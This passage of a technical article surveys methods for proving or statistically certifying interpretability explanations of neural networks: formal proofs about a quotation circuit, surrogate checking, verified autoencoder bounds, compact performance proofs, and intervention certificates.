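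He then tried a more restrictive kind of training. He froze every parameter outside the two program heads and adjusted only the matrices that determine what those heads read and write. Let $N_{\theta}$ be the full model with these trainable matrices set to $\theta$, and let $L$ be the operation that sets the outputs of both heads to zero. Once their outputs are zero, the matrices have no effect, so

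$$L(N_{\theta})(x)=L(N_{\theta_0})(x)\quad\text{for every input }x,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for their values before training. The model without the heads is exactly the same before and after training. Training therefore can't have added a route that works without them, whatever the loss function rewards.

But the frozen weights still contain the old bypass, and training can't remove it. After this training, the model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and still answered 1,256 correctly with both heads removed.

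Somani had planned to require each program head to be necessary on its own. Head 9.0 failed this test, so he changed the criterion and reported the change. He reasoned that training shouldn't create a dependence that the original model lacked. This is reasonable for preserving the model's behaviour, but the final result meets a weaker standard of necessity than the one he set in advance.

### What the proof covers

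A new search on all 1,280 prompts dropped head 9.0 and left a chain of three edges, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, from that block to program head 7.11, and from the head to the logits. The circuit resembles the quotation circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse transformer, where an early MLP also detects the quotation mark and a later head copies its type.

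Somani proved all four properties for this circuit in 67 seconds. His earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so the full set would have taken more than a week. The faster method determines which branch every activation function takes on a given prompt, then reduces the whole circuit to exact fractions, which leaves the solver nothing to search for. At this scale, proving equivalence therefore means checking all 1,280 cases in exact arithmetic. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases.

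The proof has narrow limits, most of which Somani states himself.

- It concerns a modified model. It doesn't show that the original heads followed the programs, or that the original model contained a three-edge circuit.
- It covers only the 1,280 prompts, which Somani also used to build the circuit. He reports a counterexample outside them, on a very short synthetic input.
- It compares only two tokens. The model could prefer some third token on every prompt without violating any of the four properties.
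- It applies to an exact copy of the circuit's arithmetic. The code that actually runs rounds its numbers, though the resulting logits differ by only about one part in a hundred million.

Nor has he verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

The four properties also cover only a small part of counterfactual closure. Equivalence covers the case where nothing is changed in the circuit and the rest of the network is already set to zero. Invariance usually follows from equivalence. If the reference program ignores the irrelevant details, it gives the same answer to two prompts that differ only in those details, and so does an equivalent circuit.

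Robustness comes closest to closure because it holds for every prompt and every change up to the bound. The high-level prediction is that the answer stays the same. But these changes happen after the circuit has run, when only the conversion to logits remains. They are also small. Somani used $\varepsilon=0.01$, and the smallest certified radius was 0.015, while the typical spread of the full model's activations near the output is about 0.3. Removing a component would probably move those activations much further than these changes do.

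Edge necessity requires only that each cut changes some answer, while closure requires the high-level model to predict every answer after the cut. In this circuit, each cut produced 640 wrong answers, which make up one whole class of quotations. Presumably a broken chain carries no information about the quotation mark, so the circuit always gives the same answer. A high-level model could easily include that rule. Testing all eight combinations of cuts to the three edges would take only 10,240 evaluations, but Somani reports only single cuts.

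None of the properties covers swapping an internal value between prompts, setting the surroundings to anything other than zero, or editing the weights inside the circuit. They also leave out the rest of the network, which is an even bigger omission. With the program heads removed, the rebuilt model still gets 98.1% right. If the three-edge chain were a complete explanation of the model, removing them would leave it unable to tell the two kinds of quotation apart. So if the admissible interventions include removing those heads from the full model, the explanation isn't counterfactually closed, even though all four proofs are correct.

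### Proofs about a stand-in

Somani also describes a way to test a symbolic explanation without changing the model, based on his earlier project Symbolic Circuit Distillation.

1. Train a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the circuit on a bounded domain.
2. Check on every input in that domain that the surrogate gives the same answer as the circuit.
3. Search a restricted set of program templates for a short program that fits the available examples.
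4. Ask the solver for an input in the domain where the program and the surrogate disagree.

If step 2 covers the whole domain and step 4 finds nothing, the program describes the circuit's answers there. Somani tried this on a quotation circuit and a bracket-counting circuit from the weight-sparse models. Both programs agreed with their circuits on every example used to find them. The solver proved the bracket program correct on the whole domain but refuted the quotation program with a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. On this input, the circuit outputs a single quotation mark and the program outputs a double one.

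The explanation fails even though the program's answer looks like the right way to close the quotation, because the program was supposed to describe the circuit, including any mistakes the circuit makes. The counterexample rules out only programs built from Somani's template, and a program built from a richer template might succeed.

A proof of this kind covers only outputs. The surrogate can produce the same outputs through entirely different internal steps, so the proof does not establish how the original circuit would respond to internal interventions.

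Stand-ins are common in research on larger models, where circuits often run through sparse autoencoders or transcoders. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to prove bounds on the largest difference between a stand-in's output and the original's. The bounds hold over a continuous region of activations around a sentence, large enough to include versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in.

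In GPT-2, a verifier could certify that the layer 1 autoencoder's output stays within 1 of the true activations in every coordinate for a typical sentence. The certified bound on this gap grew in later layers. Attacks designed to find large gaps also found larger ones there, so the weaker guarantees weren't just a limitation of the verifier. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the certified gap by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 under synonym changes.

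Ladner and Althoff think this partly reflects the model itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when a synonym replaces a single word. Their verifier can't yet track a region of inputs through the whole model, so they build a separate region at each layer. The bounds therefore can't be combined into a guarantee about a circuit that spans several layers.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

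Another approach uses the explanation to prove a claim about the model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so when the model reads 40, 40, 40 and 41, the 41 gets slightly more attention than the three 40s together.

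Running the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues show that a model with this architecture must be right on a sequence if it is right on a certain set of simpler ones, which use only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. There are far fewer of these to check. Even shorter proofs also rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of each number, using a worst-case bound for whatever this finding leaves out.

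| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the attention mechanism | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The proof has to allow for the unexplained parts taking whatever values do the most damage, which makes it a severe form of ablation. A less accurate explanation leaves more room for damage, so the guarantee is lower. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually higher for models whose attention matrix was closer to the explanation's simplified version.

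These proofs also handle weight edits. The theorem is that a certain calculation on the weights of any model with this architecture returns a number no higher than that model's accuracy. After an edit, a developer can repeat the calculation with the new weights to get a new valid guarantee. If the edit destroyed the mechanism, the guaranteed accuracy should drop sharply, which would show her that the old explanation no longer accounts for the model's performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes the method as a program that takes both weights and an explanation as inputs. A change of architecture would require a new theorem.

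However, the guarantee covers only accuracy on ordinary inputs, not the effect of any intervention. The bounds also become too loose as errors accumulate. In these models, the matrix that determines attention is very close to a much simpler one. But it is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, too large to guarantee anything. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers, which would be a serious obstacle for deeper networks. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, this approach still worked only on small models as of August 2026.

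### Certificates from a limited number of tests

A researcher can also give up on proving a claim for every case and bound the average over a declared population of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, requires her to state how she samples both inputs and interventions, and to use a score between 0 and 1. If she fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average lies within

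$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is about 0.03.

In practice, researchers check their results as they go and may stop when the results look good, which invalidates this guarantee. Asiaee uses bounds that hold at every point in the experiment simultaneously, so researchers can stop at any time. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to 0.07, and a version that exploits consistent scores narrows it to about 0.005. Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, if they reweight the results to match the declared population.

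On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads to their clean values in corrupted runs and measured how much of the logit difference came back. The average scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. For the largest set, 102 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 0.90, and 357 were enough to certify 0.95. But the score counts any overshoot as 1, and overshoots are common on this task. The score also measures sufficiency, so a bypass wouldn't affect it.

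The certified number depends heavily on the declared interventions. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Asiaee compressed a layer of 512 units to 256 and swapped some of the remaining units' values between images. The best compressed model agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%.

Sampling and exhaustive checking support different claims. If 1,280 fresh, randomly chosen prompts had all given correct answers, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate in the wider population was below about 0.23%. Somani can't claim that, because he used his prompts to build the circuit. But he can say that none of those 1,280 prompts fails, whereas a random sample can't rule out every failure in a larger set.

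In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) obtain a universal claim from a few tests by making a stronger assumption, that the true explanation is in their starting set of candidates. All the candidates fit the observed data. At each step, they run an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discard those whose predictions were wrong. They stop when no admissible intervention up to a chosen cost could separate the candidates that are left. If the assumption holds, each of these correctly predicts the result of every admissible intervention within that cost, including those that were never run.

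For example, in the puzzle of the two inputs that are always equal, one candidate explanation is that the output copies $X_1$, and the other is that it copies $X_2$. Starting from $(1,1)$, a researcher sets $X_2$ to 0. If the output stays at 1, she rejects the second candidate and stops, because only one is left. But suppose the network outputs 1 when either input is 1. The test would give the same result, and the remaining explanation would wrongly predict that setting $X_1$ to 0 instead turns the output off. The procedure would not detect that the network has a bypass that neither candidate includes.

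Khanzadeh and colleagues saw this happen in image classifiers. The networks received three coloured digits, used one to select another, and classified the selected digit as large or not. In the observed images colour always followed size, so accuracy on those images could not show which of these properties a network used. Using only changes to the images, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Whenever the true explanation was among the candidates, the certificate held on every admissible intervention, in all 1,728 runs.

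They also built three networks in which a separate route bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. When setting that unit was an admissible intervention and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. All the candidates described the unit's behavior the same way, so no disagreement triggered a test of it.

Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend following every certificate with random interventions, including ones on which the survivors agree. Twenty such interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates. If a certificate is wrong on a share $\rho$ of the admissible interventions, catching the error with probability $1-\beta$ takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random tests. A 95% chance of catching it therefore requires about 60 tests if the certificate is wrong on 5% of interventions, and about 3,000 if it is wrong on one in a thousand.
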